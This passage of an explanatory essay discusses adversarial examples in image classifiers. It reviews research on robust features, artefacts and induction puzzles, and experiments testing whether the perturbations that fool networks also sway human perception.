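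Even a small advantage is surprising, because robust networks are much less accurate on ImageNet itself. For one architecture, adversarial training with an L2 limit of 3 lowered ImageNet accuracy from 73.7% to 56.8% but raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 96.1% to 97.3%. Robust networks were also better starting points for detecting and outlining objects. ImageNet accuracy is therefore an incomplete measure of how useful a network's features are. Robust networks also did better than networks trained on stylised images to ignore texture, so a weaker preference for texture probably doesn't fully explain their advantage. Salman and colleagues say that Utrera and colleagues reached similar conclusions in a separate study at about the same time.

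However, the best amount of robustness varied by task. It was an L2 limit of 3 for CIFAR-10 and 1 for CIFAR-100, but about a tenth as much for most other tasks. Salman and colleagues suggest that very robust networks ignore fine details needed for tasks such as distinguishing similar aircraft. To test this, they removed fine detail from the images in every dataset by shrinking them to CIFAR-10's size and then enlarging them again. The best amount of robustness for the other tasks was then similar to that for the CIFAR datasets.

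If removing too many fragile patterns makes a network worse at new tasks, some of those patterns must be useful beyond ImageNet. The results are consistent with ordinary networks relying on some details that help only on the original task and others that help more widely.

### Artefacts that carry information

The philosopher Cameron Buckner (2020) argues in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* that some of the features networks detect may be real but accessible only to "alien" perception, while others may be artefacts of deep learning. An artefact here is a systematic pattern that an instrument or processing method creates when it acts on a signal. Unlike random noise, it can be useful for prediction.

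Lens flare is an artefact that reliably indicates a bright light near the camera's field of view, although nobody standing in the scene would see it. Another example is the ripples that appear when a filter removes the high frequencies from an image, which are caused by the Gibbs phenomenon. A sum of smooth waves that approximates a sharp edge overshoots it by about 9% of the difference in brightness, and adding more waves makes the overshoot narrower but not lower. A program could use the overshoot to find edges, but a program that measured brightness there would get the wrong answer. Whether an artefact is useful therefore depends on what someone wants to know.

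An artefact can enter the data before training, for example when one camera tints its pictures or a website resizes its images in a particular way. Testing the network on photographs from other sources would reveal it. An artefact could also come from the network's own calculations. The better check then is to vary the architecture, training method or objective and see whether the pattern persists.

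Li and colleagues ran a check of this second kind, and non-robust features did badly on it. That should raise suspicion that the features are products of supervised training. But different instruments can also detect different real things, as a microphone and a camera do. And even if the network's processing shapes these features, they do not come from the network alone, because in the relabelling experiment they predicted the labels of images that neither network had trained on. A feature can be an artefact and still carry information about what was photographed, as lens flare does.

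Buckner connects the problem to a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who called something "grue" if it is green before some future time t or blue after it. Every emerald examined so far fits "all emeralds are grue" as well as "all emeralds are green", yet the two predict different colours after t. In the same way, more images of blue-tinted ships from one source would fit "ships have this shape" and "ships have this tint" equally well. The preference for shape has to come from something else, such as other data or the way human vision evolved.

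### Is human perception the right standard?

Human vision is a poor guide to which patterns exist. Many birds have four types of colour receptor, where most people have three, and can see real differences in plumage that are invisible to us. A network could likewise detect something in an image that no person can see.

This reply works best when the correct answer does not depend on human judgement. Whether a patient has pneumonia is a fact about the patient, so a faint pattern in scans that indicates pneumonia at every hospital would be medical knowledge even if radiologists couldn't see it. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) make a similar point in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*. A model that checks whether a number is prime should give the correct answer even if a hurried person would get it wrong.

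Everyday photographs are different because people decide what counts as a cat. If an altered photograph still looks like a cat to everyone, "deer" is the wrong label. But the faint pattern that misled the network may still be common in photographs of deer, so human judgement about the label doesn't settle whether the cue is real. The network's mistake was to give that pattern more weight than the visible animal.

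### Do people respond to the same patterns?

Elsayed and colleagues tested whether perturbations designed to fool networks also affect people. They designed each perturbation to fool ten ImageNet networks at once, after adding a layer that blurred the images roughly as the eye does. The perturbations changed every pixel by up to 32 on the 0–255 scale, which is large enough to see. Thirty-eight people viewed each picture for about 63 milliseconds and then chose between two classes, such as cat and dog. As a control, some pictures had the same perturbation flipped upside down.

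People made more mistakes when the perturbation was the right way up. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) describe an experiment with the same number of participants, the same limit and almost the same classes, so it may be the same data. They found that errors rose by 4 to 9 percentage points over the control. With unlimited time, a separate group still made errors on 13.5% of the cat and dog pictures, compared with 8.9% for the control. Some of the effect may therefore have come from perturbations that hid important parts of the animal.

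To check that the perturbations pushed people towards a particular class, Elsayed and colleagues also included pictures for which both options were wrong. For example, an aeroplane altered so that the networks would classify it as a dog might appear with only "cat" and "dog" as answers. If the perturbation only hid parts of the aeroplane, people would have no reason to prefer "dog".

Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, tested whether people can guess how a machine labels an image. In most of their eight experiments, participants saw strange images and chose the label they thought a network had given each one. Many of the images were patterns or coloured static that an attacker had generated from scratch, rather than photographs with faint changes. Zhou and Firestone reported that between 81% and 98% of participants agreed with the network more often than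 chance would predict.

That measure counts people who beat chance, however slightly. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, calculated that about 45% of blindfolded participants would have counted as agreeing with the network in the task with 48 labels. They also used the same data to calculate how often people and networks agreed on average.

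| Images and choices | Average agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial patterns, network's label or a random one | 74.2% | 50% |
| Artificial patterns, network's first or second choice | 61.6% | 50% |
| Artificial patterns, 48 labels | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Coloured static, eight images | 29.0% | 12.5% |
| Altered handwritten digits, nine labels | 16.0% | 11.1% |
| Photographs with a small patch of noise, two labels | 73.5% | 50% |
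| Altered 3D objects, two labels | 59.6% | 50% |

People did better than chance in every task, but often because the alternatives were easy to dismiss. In a new experiment, Dujmović and colleagues showed people ten of the artificial patterns with four labels each. People chose the network's label 49.8% of the time when the other labels were random. When the other labels shared obvious features with the image, such as an orange curve that could be a volcano or a table lamp, this fell to 28.5%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. The network was more than 99% confident in its label, even with all 1,000 classes available. People can therefore often see why a network chose a label, but the features they see usually fit other labels too.

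Zhou and Firestone doubted that people could detect the faintest perturbations, such as the one in a well-known picture of a panda that a network calls a gibbon. They attribute this partly to the limits of the eye. They also suggest that people can say a cloud looks like a dog without thinking it is one, while a classifier has to choose a label either way. Dujmović and colleagues reply that eyesight can't be the main reason, because networks are also fooled by changes in an object's colour or pose that people can easily see.

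### Faint changes and unlimited time

Veerabadran and colleagues' later experiments are more relevant to ordinary adversarial examples because they used pixel changes of only 2 to 16 on the 0–255 scale. In one, 389 people saw two altered copies of the same picture for as long as they liked. An attack had pushed one copy towards one wrong class, such as cat, and the other towards a different wrong class, such as truck. Participants were asked which copy looked more like a cat in some rounds and which looked more like a truck in others. The visible content couldn't explain their choices because it was the same in both copies. A general loss of quality couldn't explain them either, because the preferred copy changed with the question.

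People chose the copy that the attack had pushed towards the named class 5 to 7 percentage points more often than chance, averaged over all perturbation sizes. Two similar experiments gave biases of 3 to 5 and 5 to 7 points. The effect grew with perturbation size but was detectable even at a size of 2, where people made the choice the attack favoured 52% of the time. A network that the attack had not used made that choice 85.3% of the time, so people's deviation from the 50% expected by chance was less than a tenth of the network's.

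These results show that patterns networks respond to can also affect people. They also make it less likely that all such patterns are artefacts of one type of network, since human vision and the networks work and learn very differently. Perturbations made with convolutional networks influenced people, and so did those made with self-attention networks, which directly compare distant parts of an image. When the two were compared, people preferred the self-attention versions, whose changes followed the edges of objects more closely.

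But the bias appeared when people had to choose between two nearly identical pictures. When they had to name what was in a single altered picture, they made relatively few errors, even with changes of 16. The main difference between people and networks may therefore be how much weight they give these patterns compared with the rest of the image.

The experiments also used perturbations designed to fool several networks at once, which favours patterns that many networks share. Perturbations that exploit a quirk of one network might not influence people at all. An experiment could test this by showing people Nakkiran's non-transferring examples alongside ordinary ones, with the same question and perturbation size.
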